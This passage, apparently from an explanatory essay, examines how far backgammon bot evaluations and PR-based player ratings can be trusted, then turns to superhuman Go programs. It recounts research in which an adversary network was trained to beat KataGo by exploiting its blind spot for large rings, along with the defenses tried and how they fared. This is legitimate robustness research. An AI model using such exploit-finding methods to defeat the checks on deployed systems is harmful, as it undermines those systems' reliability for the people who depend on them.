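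In the new test, GNU's full rollouts are closer to eXtreme Gammon's full rollouts than Roller++ is. The order was the opposite in 2012, but that test used different positions and compared choices instead of equities. The two sets of full rollouts differ by an average of 17 thousandths of a point, partly because of luck. Backgammon Galaxy concedes that among the strongest engines, "determining which rollout to trust remains challenging".

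## What a human can still check

Players can settle some disputes without deciding which rollout to trust. Near the end of a game, a computer can work out the exact answer, and anyone can confirm it with arithmetic. In other positions, a person can sometimes show that a bot's figure is impossible, or notice that the bot is playing badly. Often, though, a strong player can only suspect that the bot is wrong.

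### Exact answers

A two-sided bear-off database stores the exact chance of winning for positions in which both players only have to take off their remaining checkers. A program calculates these chances by working backwards from the end of the game.

Suppose X has three checkers left, on the 6-, 5- and 3-points, and has rolled a 6-1. O has one checker left, on the 6-point. X takes off a checker with the 6 and must play the 1 as either 5/4 or 3/2.

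1. Start with X's final roll. If X's last two checkers are on the 5- and 2-points, 19 of the 36 dice combinations take both off. If they are on the 4- and 3-points, only 17 do.
2. Go back to O's roll before that. O wins at once with 27 of the 36 combinations. The other nine leave O's checker on the 3-point or lower, where any roll will take it off next time, so X gets exactly one more roll.
3. Go back to X's choice. After 3/2, X wins 9/36 × 19/36 = 13.2% of the time. After 5/4, X wins 9/36 × 17/36 = 11.8%. The right play is 3/2.

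The program does the same for X's other rolls and averages the results to get the value of the position before the roll. Because checkers only move forward in a bear-off, each position depends only on positions that the program has already solved. The calculation uses no neural network estimates, and a skeptic can recompute any entry from the later positions it leads to.

The limit is the size of the table. A player can arrange up to eight checkers on the six home-board points in 3,003 ways, which makes about 9 million pairs of positions. With up to 11 checkers each there are about 153 million pairs, and with up to 15 there are 2.9 billion. According to GNU Backgammon's *Generate your own*, the program's generator can build two-sided tables for up to 11 checkers. Hugh Sconyers built one for all 15. Debian's *makebearoff*, a manual page for GNU's generator, describes two-sided tables as exact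 and one-sided tables as approximate. One-sided tables cover each player's position separately, which is why Jellyfish misplayed some endings when it was far behind.

A table can also hold exact doubling decisions. Strehl used such a table to compare two ways of handling the cube. It covers up to eight checkers a side and accounts for a possible double before every roll.

Hypergammon, a variant with the usual rules but only three checkers a side, is completely solved (Keith, 2018, *Hypergammon Fun*). It has about 8 million positions. A program gives every unfinished position a value of zero, then repeatedly recalculates each value from the positions that can follow it until the values stop changing, which takes about 150 rounds. It can't simply work backwards through the positions, because a hit sends a checker back and a position can recur. The GNU Backgammon manual prints the equities for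 one random position so that people who build their own table can check it. The values should be nearly identical, though rounding and the choice of when to stop can cause small differences.

Full backgammon has about 18.5 quintillion positions, so nobody can build such a table for it. Some positions may not have an exact equity if the cube has no limit. Strehl notes that people have constructed positions in which it seems right for both sides to keep redoubling, which would leave the average result undefined, though nobody has proved this.

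### How bots compare with the exact answers

Snowie played Bower's test race well, but it did much worse in a bear-off Zare checked, in which Black had to decide whether to redouble. Snowie's database gave the exact chance of winning, 71.8%, but the program still had to estimate the value of the cube.

| Method | Equity if Black redoubles | Equity if Black waits |
|---|---|---|
| Snowie rollout, 2,592 games | 0.812 ± 0.002 | 0.827 ± 0.003 |
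| Exact database | 0.815 | 0.775 |

The rollout favored waiting, but redoubling is better by 0.040. Snowie overestimated the value of waiting by 0.052, about 17 times its reported margin of error. Zare traced the mistake to the next turn. If Black waited and both sides took off two checkers, Black would redouble, and Snowie would wrongly accept for White. Waiting was therefore better only against an opponent who made the same mistake.

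A person can check a similar decision by hand. Suppose both players have six checkers on their 1-points and the player about to roll doubles. Each side needs three rolls to finish, or two if either of the first two is a double. The chance of finishing in two is 11/36. The opponent wins only by finishing in two rolls when the doubler doesn't, which happens

11/36 × 25/36 = 21.2%

of the time. Owning the cube is worthless here, because the opponent is never the favorite before a roll unless that roll is certain to win. The opponent therefore needs a 25% chance to accept, and should pass. Accepting loses an average of 1.15 points, compared with 1 for passing.

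In a newsgroup discussion, Zare said Snowie rated this kind of position as almost a take. That fits the usual break-even point of about 21.5%, which allows for some value in owning the cube.

GNU Backgammon's programmers also overestimated how well it handled simple endings. *The status of gnubg?* (Tikuisis, 2020) quotes a message in which Schønning-Johansen wrote that for many years he had thought the program's race network was close to perfect, and hadn't looked into it much. He now realized that it misplayed many positions. He could calculate some of them exactly, but far too slowly for normal play.

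For longer races, people can use a formula to look for large errors. Ross, Benjamin and Munson (2007), in *Estimating Winning Probabilities in Backgammon Races*, examined a method by Kleinman that treats each side as a single checker running down a long track. Let *D* be the lead of the player about to roll, in steps, plus 4 for having the next turn, and let *S* be the total number of steps both sides still need. The chance of winning is then approximately

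Φ(*D* / √(2.26 × *S*)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the player about to roll needs 80 steps and the opponent needs 88, *D* is 12, *S* is 168 and the answer is about 73%. At the board, players calculate *D*²/*S* and look up the result in a memorized table, which avoids the square root.

The formula matches the single-checker model to within about 0.2 percentage points, but the model mostly ignores the parts of rolls that real players waste when bearing off. Schønning-Johansen guessed that a formula of this kind was less accurate than GNU's network. A player could use the formula to show that an estimate of 60% in this race was wrong, but not to tell whether 72% or 73% was closer.

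### A bound worked out by hand

In September 2020, Schønning-Johansen rolled out an ending in which X was almost certain to lose and the only real question was how often X would lose a gammon. X was about to roll and had not taken off any checkers. Seven were on the 7-point, one was on the 11-point, and the rest were home. O had 13 checkers left.

A rollout of 1,296 games without lookahead put the chance of a gammon at 14.77%. A rollout with two rolls of lookahead put it at 2.79%. Schønning-Johansen had expected about 15%, so he wrote, "I do not believe this result at all!" and suspected a bug in the second rollout.

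Heled (2020), in *Bug in rollout ?*, quotes a reply by Theodore Hwa, who showed with a short calculation that the first rollout was the one to doubt. X was virtually certain to take off a checker within five rolls, so O could win a gammon only by finishing in four. Four ordinary rolls take off eight checkers, and each double can take off two more. To remove 13, O needed at least three doubles in four rolls. Hwa estimated the chance as

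4 × (1/6)³ = 1.85%.

This counts the case of four doubles four times. The exact chance of at least three is

[4 × 5 + 1] / 6⁴ = 21/1,296 = 1.62%.

The mistake doesn't change the conclusion, because 14.77% is far above either figure. The reported standard error was 0.78 percentage points, so luck can't explain the gap.

The calculation also shows where to look for the fault. However well O plays, O can finish in four rolls at most 1.62% of the time, so most of the gammons in the first rollout must have come from games in which X failed to take off a checker in five rolls. Schønning-Johansen then checked a random sample of the recorded games and found that GNU was bringing X's checkers home very badly.

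Michel (2020), replying in the same discussion, called this a weak spot in the network's evaluations, not a simple coding error. Seven checkers on the 7-point would never occur in real play and were unlikely to have come up in training. A database covering positions back to the 11-point should remove the problem. One reaching only to the 7-point would help but could create another. If the network rated positions higher than the database did, the program might leave the checker on the 11-point, outside the database's range, where the network's estimate would still apply.

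Michel also refined the bound to about 1%. Each time O rolls a double, X generally has to roll an ordinary number, so he replaced 1/6 with 1/6 × 5/6 = 5/36. He concluded that the rollout with lookahead was much better but "still far from perfect". The evidence that it was far from perfect is weaker, because the 2.79% had a standard error of 1.19 percentage points and its gap from 1% could be mostly luck.

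Players can also compare figures that should agree. Cross (2003), in *GNUBG gammon bug*, reported a GNU rollout that gave a 0.0% chance of losing a gammon. GNU's own evaluation and Snowie's evaluations and rollouts all put the chance at 2–3% for the two best plays. The disagreement was good evidence that something was wrong with the rollout, but this check relied on other estimates, whereas Hwa's had needed only the number of checkers and the dice.

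### Watching the bot play

A calculation like Hwa's is possible only when the outcome depends on a few simple events. In other positions, players can follow Woolsey's advice and look at the bot's first plays in a rollout. GNU's "temperature map" displays the results of the different rolls. Michel pointed out that in the 2020 position, the map showed GNU playing many of X's first rolls badly.

Zare's favorite method was Jellyfish's interactive rollout, in which a person plays the moves and can ask the bot for advice. This helped him see which positions Jellyfish misplayed, and he felt he understood the position better afterwards. But the method took up his time and left out the doubling cube. It also depends on the person recognizing a bad move. That was easy when GNU was wasting moves in a race, but much harder in the middle-game positions where Woolsey couldn't explain why Snowie's evaluation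 had changed.

Players who can't judge the moves can still look at the settings. Zare wanted a published rollout to state these details:

- the bot and its version
- how far it looked ahead and how many candidate plays it considered
- where it stopped each game
- how it handled the cube and the match score
- the number of games and, ideally, the random seed, so that someone else could repeat the rollout

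Repeating a rollout with the same seed shows only that someone reported it correctly. Changing the settings tests whether the result depends on how the bot plays. In the 2020 case, adding lookahead cut the gammon rate by more than 80%, a clear warning that the bot was misplaying the position on at least one setting. Searching deeper can also fail to help if the bot considers too few plays. Zare often found that Snowie's search had left out the play it would choose with more lookahead.

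When comparing two choices, readers also need to know the margin of error for the difference between their equities. In Zare's five rollouts of 36 games, the equity after a double varied by 0.330, and the equity without one varied by 0.192. The difference between them varied by only 0.138, because both figures came from the same games and a lucky run raised both. It averaged 0.054 in favor of doubling, close to the 0.061 in the rollout of 1,440 games. Someone who looked only at the separate equities would have thought the decision much less certain than it was.

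### When a player disagrees

In most disagreements, a player can't point to a violated bound or an obviously bad move. The only evidence against the bot is that a good player doesn't believe it, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often good players turn out to be right when they disagree with the bot.

Zare advised the beginner brad to accept evaluations with lookahead "as gospel". He said that when he was starting out, the bots were right in perhaps 90% of the cases where they disagreed with him. He joked that they were right only 87–88% of the time now that he was much stronger. When someone asked for his evidence, he explained that he was joking and that he was right more than 13% of the time when he disagreed with any bot he had encountered.

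Neither number in the joke is a measurement. But as players improve, they do stop making many of the mistakes that used to cause disagreements with the bot. The remaining disagreements are harder, so the bot may still be right in most of them. Even Woolsey's doubts about Snowie usually turned out to be wrong.

Here is a simplified example with invented rates. A player disagrees with a bot on 1,000 decisions, and the bot is right on 900 of them. In 100 of the 1,000, the position is of a type the player knows the bot handles badly, such as a back game, and the bot is right on only 60 of those. A deeper check, such as a long rollout with a stronger bot, gives the right answer 80% of the time. Each wrong choice loses 0.05 points.

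| Policy | Bot's mistakes corrected | Bot's correct verdicts overturned | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the bot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always override it | 100 | 900 | −40 |
| Override it only in the suspect types | 40 | 60 | −1 |
| Send every disagreement to the check | 80 | 180 | −5 |
| Send only the suspect types to the check | 32 | 12 | +1 |

Even in the suspect positions, overriding the bot loses, because the bot is still right more often than the player. Checking those positions gains because the check is right 80% of the time and the bot only 60%. Over all 1,000 disagreements the bot is right 90% of the time, so the same check does more harm than good. When all mistakes cost the same, the average gain from checking a disagreement is

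0.05 × (*q* − *b*),

where *q* is how often the check is right and *b* is how often the bot is right. A very accurate rollout would be worth using on every disagreement if it took no time. If the bot's mistakes in back games cost 0.2 points each, as Dahl thought possible for Jellyfish, selective checking gains more than the table shows.

Time is another reason to be selective. *Mistake, errors and statistics* (2024) describes one player's 343 online matches, in which GNU marked 9,460 errors in 39,690 positions. The player made 4,120 of them, about 12 a match. Rolling out all 4,120 properly would take a long time, but the player could check one or two from each match fairly quickly.

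The selection works only if the player knows where the bot is weak. Zare, for example, distrusted Snowie's cube decisions late in the bear-off. He also distrusted current bots on whether a player was "too good to double", meaning that playing on for a gammon was worth more than doubling and winning one point. Another warning sign was a position that led to many others the bot didn't understand.

Programs can do some of the selecting. Tikuisis suggested that GNU keep a database of its own blunders by recording every position where lookahead differed from its static evaluation by a large enough amount. This would find mistakes that lookahead corrects, but not ones that remain at every depth.

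Strehl selected positions by comparing PureTD, which had learned to use the cube through self-play, with a program that used a similar network and a conventional cube formula. Over 20,000 games, they disagreed on 97,358 checker plays and 7,917 cube decisions, which GNU evaluated with four rolls of lookahead. PureTD came out ahead by 0.0094 points a game overall. But in the 750 cases where PureTD would pass a double and the other program would take it, GNU rated taking better by an average of about 0.02 points per decision.

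A user of PureTD might therefore want to check its passes while trusting it more elsewhere. Rolling out some of the 750 positions with eXtreme Gammon would be a better test than using GNU. An older version of GNU took too many doubles at the same depth, and the program whose decisions differed from PureTD's used a cube formula modeled on GNU's.

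## Scoring human players by the bot

Most players have a bot analyze a whole match and look first at a single number, their average error, instead of checking its verdicts one at a time. This number began as a study aid and now determines who can call themselves a grandmaster.

### From errors to a rating

As in the comparisons between bots, the program adds up the equity that a player's choices lose. It then divides by a count of moves or decisions, but programs differ in what they count:

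- Snowie's error rate is the total loss times 1,000, divided by all the moves both players made.
- GNU Backgammon's error rate is the total loss times 1,000, divided by the player's own unforced moves and close or actual cube decisions.
- eXtreme Gammon's performance rating (PR) is the total loss times 500, divided by the player's own non-obvious decisions.

eXtreme Gammon leaves out forced moves, moves where the best and worst choices differ by less than 0.001, and doubles that are clearly wrong to offer. It always counts a double that a player actually makes, and every decision to take or pass.

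Suppose a player loses 0.88 points in a match where each side moves 100 times. The player has 85 moves that count and 25 cube decisions, 110 in all.

PR = 500 × 0.88 / 110 = 4.0

GNU's rate = 1,000 × 0.88 / 110 = 8.0

Snowie's rate = 1,000 × 0.88 / 200 = 4.4

This assumes that GNU and eXtreme Gammon count the same decisions, which is only roughly true. *Play and analyse backgammon with gnubg*, from the games site PlayStrategy, makes the same assumption and halves GNU's rate to get a PR. Snowie's rate has no fixed conversion, because its ratio to GNU's rate depends on how many real decisions the player faced. GNU's rate is 1.8 times Snowie's in this example, but the GNU Backgammon manual page *Overall rating* reports an average of 1.4 over about 300 matches.

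The labels don't match either. *eXtreme Gammon*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists a PR of 4.5 as "World Class". That PR corresponds to about 9 on GNU's scale, where the manual calls it "Advanced".

People have disagreed about what to count. eXtreme Gammon's makers call Snowie's method "inherently flawed" because a player in a hopeless position can improve their rate by playing ten more meaningless moves instead of resigning. Zare (2006) had already defended Snowie's method against GNU's in *Normalizing Errors*. For example, a player who attacks too much often leaves the opponent stuck on the bar and so has many more real decisions than the opponent. Suppose this player loses 0.60 points over 60 decisions and the opponent loses 0.50 over 40. Their PRs are 5.0 and 6.25, so the player who gave up more equity has the better rating. Snowie divides both totals by the same number, so it would rank them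 the other way round.

### From Johanni's list to grandmaster titles

By 2001 the German player Harald Johanni was publishing a ranking based on Snowie's analysis of recorded matches. He ran Snowie with two rolls of lookahead and rolled out every error above 0.1. Bower reported that Dirk Schiemann led the list, losing 2.927 thousandths of a point per move over 17 matches. Nobody else was below 3, and only 13 players were below 4. The 17 players in the top 30 with at least five analyzed matches, including Ballard, Magriel, Goulding and Robertie, averaged 3.93.

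The list was one player's project. In 2014 the Backgammon Masters Awarding Body (BMAB) set up a board to award international titles on the same principle. USBGF's *Backgammon Masters Awarding Body (BMAB)*, a page by the American federation, gives the thresholds:

| Title or level | Highest PR allowed |
|---|---|
| Super Grandmaster | 2.5 |
| Grandmaster | 4 |
| Master | 6.5 |
| Advanced | 10 |
| Intermediate | 16 |

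BMAB awards titles based on a player's average PR, and winning matches doesn't count. Under its rules, updated in June 2024, players must play live, with a clock, in matches of at least seven points. They film and transcribe the matches, and BMAB runs each one through eXtreme Gammon at least twice and keeps the lower PR. The average covers the player's most recent matches, going back until their lengths add up to 300 points, or about 43 seven-point matches. A player who earns a title keeps it for life.

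Some events reward both winning and a good PR. UKBGF, the British federation, describes a BMAB weekend for 24 players with prizes for the most wins and for the best PR. According to Backgammon Galaxy's *Rules*, the Ultimate Backgammon Championship gives points for winning a match and for having the better PR in it. Zare's objection could affect the standings there, because a player could give up more equity than the opponent and still win the PR points.

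Players also prepare for the grading. ANZBGF's *What is the BMAB?*, written for players in Australia and New Zealand, tells would-be grandmasters to analyze their games at home with the official settings and "play like hell".

### Less luck, but not none

Like the bot benchmarks, PR removes most of the luck of the dice, which makes differences in skill easier to measure. Bower played 81 seven-point matches against Jellyfish, and Snowie's analysis gave error rates of 5.042 for Bower and 1.502 for Jellyfish, with 95% margins of 0.347 and 0.139. The gap is about nine times the combined margin.

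A similar comparison works for two human players. *Confidence intervals for PR* gives one player's rating as 5.259 ± 0.141 over 69,737 decisions. If that is a 95% range and two players' errors vary about as much as this player's, a gap of 2 PR points will exceed the margin of error after about 700 decisions each, or roughly seven matches with 100 decisions per player. A 2-point gap has only a small effect on results. OpenGammon's *Win Probability by PR Difference*, based on 3.3 million matches, found that players with a 10-point advantage won between 59.7% and 73.4% of the time, depending on match length. If a 2-point advantage is worth a fifth as much, the better player wins at most about 55% of matches. By Bower's estimate, it takes about 400 matches to establish an edge of that size from results alone.

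One match is still far too short to measure a player's average PR. By the same calculation, the margin of error for 100 decisions is about 3.7 PR points, so a player who averages 5.3 could easily score 2 or 9.

This limits PR as evidence of cheating. Someone who copies a bot's moves in an online match will have a PR near zero, but an honest player will sometimes have a very low PR in a short match with easy decisions. A cheat who consults the bot only about the hardest positions will look like an ordinary strong player. A long run of improbably good matches is much better evidence than a single such match. BMAB partly avoids the problem by grading only live play. Its other safeguards mostly target selective reporting. Individual applicants must name their tournaments beforehand, submit every match from those events, and publish unedited videos that others can compare with the transcripts.

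### The same mistake at different prices

A player's average error is only as meaningful as the individual errors in it. Snowie scored the safe play as an error of 0.151 or 0.075, depending on the cube, but the size of the error also varied with the match score. When Woolsey tried the play at every score in a five-point match, the error was 0.196 with the player leading 1–0, 0.073 with the player trailing 0–2, and zero with the player leading 2–1. At 2–1, Snowie predicted that the opponent would double and the player would pass after either move, so the choice didn't matter.

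Some of the figures Woolsey called distortions accurately measure the points a mistake loses. If the opponent is about to double and the player will take, a mistake now loses twice as many points. But the figure doesn't measure how badly the player misunderstood the position, which is how most people read it.

Jeremy Bagai found a problem that is harder to excuse, in Fortuitous Press' *E.M.G. Woes*. In a match, a bot chooses the play that gives the best chance of winning the match. To report an error, it converts the lost chance into the equivalent in a money game:

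error = 2 × chance lost / (chance after winning the current stake − chance after losing it).

Bagai considered a player who needs three points and is offered a double. If the player passes, the opponent will need only one more point, and the player's chance of winning the match is 24.9%. If the player takes, the match depends on this game, because the player can redouble at once with nothing to lose. The player has a 19.8% chance of winning the game, so taking loses 5.1 percentage points. Three different scores lead to exactly this choice:

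| Points needed by player and opponent | Cube if taken | Match chance after winning the old stake | Error reported by GNU | Error reported by Snowie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 2 | 50.0% | 0.407 | 0.425 |
| 3 and 3 | 4 | 75.1% | 0.203 | 0.212 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 100% | 0.136 | 0.141 |

In the first row, GNU's error is 2 × 5.1 / (50.0 − 24.9), or about 0.41. The options and the loss are the same in every row, but the reported error varies by a factor of three. It depends on what would have happened if the player had won at the old stake, which is no longer possible once the opponent has doubled.

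Bagai tried a different scale that removed the inconsistency, but it measured the two players' errors in different units. He concluded that the errors bots calculate are comparable at the same score but not reliably between scores. His criticism affects ratings, because PR averages errors from many scores, but not how well the bots play, since they choose moves by match-winning chances. eXtreme Gammon still uses the conversion, and *Explore EMG Normalization* (Madsen, 2026) examines how it does so.

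Over many long matches, much of this may average out. Zare's error rate in 2006 was 3.63 in three-point matches, 3.69 in five-point matches, 3.43 in those of seven points or more, and 3.74 in money games. But in one-point matches, where the cube and gammons don't matter, it was only 1.71. Zare's opponents showed the same pattern, with 6.29 in one-point matches and 11.17 in longer ones. BMAB's seven-point minimum therefore excludes one-point matches, the worst case. PlayStrategy so far rates only single-point games but applies the usual PR bands, so its players probably look much stronger than they would in a normal match.

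### Playing the opponent, and playing like the bot

Bots assume that the opponent plays as well as they do. A person may double too early because the opponent is likely to pass, or make a second-best move that the opponent will probably answer badly. Bower gave such plays as one reason a person could have a higher error rate than an equally good bot. When someone asked whether eXtreme Gammon should draw conclusions from an opponent's odd double, Chow (2022) replied that this "violates the philosophy upon which these bots are based".

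*Mistake, errors and statistics* covers Madsen's own online matches, in which he doubled 39 times when he should have played on for a gammon. GNU rated these doubles as errors of 0.13 on average. But eight opponents wrongly accepted, and their mistakes were large enough to gain him an average of 0.15 over the 39 doubles. So these "errors" may have helped him slightly, though the sample is very small. He also doubled too early 95 times. Those doubles lost an average of 0.14 and gained only 0.03 from opponents who wrongly passed.

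Even the profitable group barely affects a rating. The 39 doubles lost about 5 points in total by the bot's evaluation, and Madsen made roughly half of the 39,690 decisions in the collection, so they added about 0.13 to his PR. For most players, "I was playing the opponent" can't explain much of a bad PR, though a player who specializes in beating weak opponents might make such doubles more often.

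It is harder to measure how much PR rewards people for resembling the bot. In an extreme case from GNU's manual, GNU without lookahead analyzes a game between itself and a stronger version that looks two rolls ahead. The error totals make the weaker version the favorite, because every disagreement counts as an error by the stronger one. As an unbiased alternative, the manual recommends the luck-adjusted result, which applies the variance reduction used in rollouts to the actual match. The luck-adjusted result is noisier than PR, which is probably why organizers prefer PR.

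The effect is likely to be smaller for people, since today's bots are much better than the players they grade. The 17 leading players on Johanni's list averaged 3.93, compared with 1.50 for Jellyfish in Bower's matches. The analyses weren't identical, but Snowie's bias would have to be almost five times Bower's guess of 0.5 to explain the whole gap. The effect should matter even less when comparing two humans, unless one has studied the bot's style far more closely than the other.

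Madsen's collection offers another check, because he had GNU analyze the same matches at five depths. The overall picture of his errors looked somewhat different with no lookahead or one roll, but was mostly similar with two, three and four rolls. Evaluations of individual moves were less stable. GNU rated one of Madsen's moves as an error of 0.259 with three rolls of lookahead and 0.160 with four, and many of the largest disagreements were in back games. A rating can therefore be fairly reliable even when GNU badly misjudges some of the moves behind it. This test would miss any mistake that GNU makes at every depth, but the OpenGammon figures compare PRs with match results, and players with clearly better PRs did win more matches.

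This evidence supports using PR to tell a master from an intermediate player, but not to rank two grandmasters whose ratings differ by 0.2. Even over 300 points of matches, the sampling margin is about half a PR point in either direction. A player whose true average is 4.3 would get a PR of 4.0 or better in about one such series in eight, and at least once in three series about a third of the time. BMAB titles are permanent, so a player who earns one through a single good series keeps it.

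Equal PRs also don't guarantee equal results. Chow (2016) pointed out that a player who raises the stakes in favorable positions can win more often than a timid one who loses equity at the same rate.

### Dependence on one program

Every BMAB title depends on eXtreme Gammon. The US Backgammon Federation gave the program's author, Xavier Dufaure de Citres, a lifetime achievement award in 2019 and credits the software with having "transformed backgammon". The Gammon Press's *Software Review* (2017) told serious players that they had to own it.

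In July 2023 the Financial Times published an article by Oliver Roeder headlined "Backgammon's AI super-brain is for sale". *Revolutionizing Backgammon*, a web summary of the news, put the asking price at $1 million to $2 million and noted that prestigious tournaments judged players by the program's assessment. Some players had discussed buying it together. The program's website still names GameSite 2000 Ltd as the owner. According to eXtreme Gammon, Dufaure de Citres founded that company with Michelle Dufaure de Citres in 2000. The site doesn't mention a sale, and its copyright notice ends in 2017. Development seems to have slowed long before 2023. In a newsgroup thread by Chow and MK (2021), MK dated version 2.1 to 2014 and asked why a beta of version 3 had never led to a release.

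An unchanging judge is useful for a title system because a PR of 4.0 means the same thing every year, but the judge's blind spots also remain. If BMAB switched to a stronger bot, everyone's PR would shift, and old titles would no longer be strictly comparable with new ones. Players on Backgammon Galaxy already face a similar problem, because the site analyzes games with GNU at a depth that depends on the user's subscription. Free members get one roll of lookahead, the next tier gets four, and the most expensive gets rollouts, so two people could play the same moves and receive different ratings.

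## Superhuman Go programs that humans can beat

Backgammon bots earned their reputation on positions from ordinary games, which nobody had chosen to make the bots fail. In Go, researchers tested a superhuman program against an opponent that searched for its weak points, and the program lost almost every game.

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Go has no dice or other element of chance. David Wu published the program KataGo in 2019, and many professionals now use it for analysis. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses both outputs to explore how the game might continue. Programmers measure the amount of search in "visits", roughly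 the number of positions the program examines before each move.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second network, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game to the full program, so it first faced early versions of KataGo, then later versions, then versions that searched more.

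The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo sometimes passed while a few enemy stones were still inside its territory. Under the computer rules in use, that territory didn't count. When the researchers prevented these early passes, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

They then repeated the training against the repaired program, and the new adversary exploited a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

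This "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the attack still won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, the attack won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

KataGo beats professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, but amateurs beat the adversary, so no single rating scale can describe all of them. A rating like those on FIBS would not have revealed the problem.

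People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a professional beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

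### Repairs that worked against the old attack

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. But after further training against the repaired network, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

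Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested Wu's repair and two other defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the second defense, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, which doesn't build up its picture of the board from small neighborhoods as KataGo's convolutional network does. Wu had suggested that, because of this design, KataGo might have learned a local test of whether a group is safe, which fails for large rings.

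The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defense:

| Defense | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on known attacks, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made KataGo harder to beat. One attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring, with a different size or different stones inside. People find these versions about equally easy to defend against, and a novice can learn the general idea quickly, but the defended programs seem to have learned only the examples.

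One completely different attack got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for nothing, which later brought a dead group back to life. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, and thought that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a program. Finding the attacks took much more. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method called MADRID, which searches, without training an attacker, for situations that a program handles badly. A method like this could enlarge the collection, but a Go program trained on it would still have to withstand new attackers.

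### The 2026 series

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, was given a large head start against KataGo and won a three-game series by two games to one. PC Gamer reported the win under the headline *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, which omits the head start.

Shin placed two stones before KataGo's first move, an advantage worth about 17 points of territory according to the Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报, 2026) in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*. Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), these conditions were meant to give both sides an equal chance, because people can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms.

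Shin lost the first game badly. He won the second by 4.5 points after playing a long standard opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won the third by 11.5 points. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (Hong Kong Economic Journal 信報, 2026) described that game as a contest over territory without a fierce middle-game fight. Neither newspaper mentions a cyclic attack, and Shin's cautious approach was very different from that kind of attack.

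KataGo gained ground even in the games it lost. If Shin started 18.5 points ahead, as the Journal reported, KataGo made up about 14 points in the second game and about 7 in the third. The Journal put Shin's chance of winning at the start of the third game at 99%, although he had already lost once from the same start. That figure presumably came from a Go program and assumed that both sides would play like a Go program, much as a backgammon rollout assumes that both sides will play like the bot.

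Shin's three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but they suggest that KataGo's normal strength, at 20 seconds per move, is very roughly two stones above the best human's. Pelrine had beaten KataGo after giving it a nine-stone handicap. The two players faced different versions under different conditions, but nobody could give any recent version nine stones and win by playing good Go. Pelrine's win is therefore evidence about KataGo's weakest point rather than its normal strength.

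### Why self-play leaves gaps

Self-play corrects an error only if a training game exposes it. Suppose KataGo's network wrongly rates a ring of White's stones as safe. In a training game the same network also plays Black, so Black doesn't try to surround the ring. The ring survives, and the result appears to confirm the rating. An opponent without this error would have captured the ring, but self-play never includes one.

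More search helps only partly, because the search uses the same network to choose which continuations to examine. Tseng and colleagues considered self-play a likely cause of the weakness, since the vision transformer shared it with the convolutional networks, but they couldn't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it.

Tesauro had warned of something similar in 1995, when he credited the dice with keeping TD-Gammon from settling on a strategy that worked only against itself. He expected self-play in games without dice to need added randomness, such as random starting positions or some of the moves chosen at random. But KataGo's overall strategy was superb, and it failed only in particular kinds of position. Wu's fix resembled Tesauro's idea of random starting positions, except that Wu chose the positions by hand, and it protected KataGo mainly against attacks close to the ones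 he had included.

### How far the dice protect backgammon

Dice make this kind of failure less likely in backgammon, partly by adding variety to the training games. Either player's roll can also ruin a long plan at any point, whereas a Go attacker can build a trap over dozens of moves against an opponent whose replies are fairly predictable. The value of a backgammon position tends to change gradually, while in Go one stone can decide whether a ring is complete.

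But players still choose their plays, so one who wants a back game can keep leaving blots until the bot has hit enough of them. Adams beat online bots this way, but only in one-point matches, where gammons and the cube don't matter, and from a starting position with extra checkers back.

In a normal money game, the bad plays needed to reach the back game cost something. Let *c* be their average cost per game, *f* the share of games that reach the intended position, *s* the stake by then and *g* the attacker's average win from there as a multiple of that stake. The attacker's average profit per game is

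*f* × *s* × *g* − *c*.

Suppose that steering costs 0.3 points a game and succeeds one time in five, and that the attacker then wins an average of 0.2 times the stake. With the cube on 2, the result is

0.2 × 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.22,

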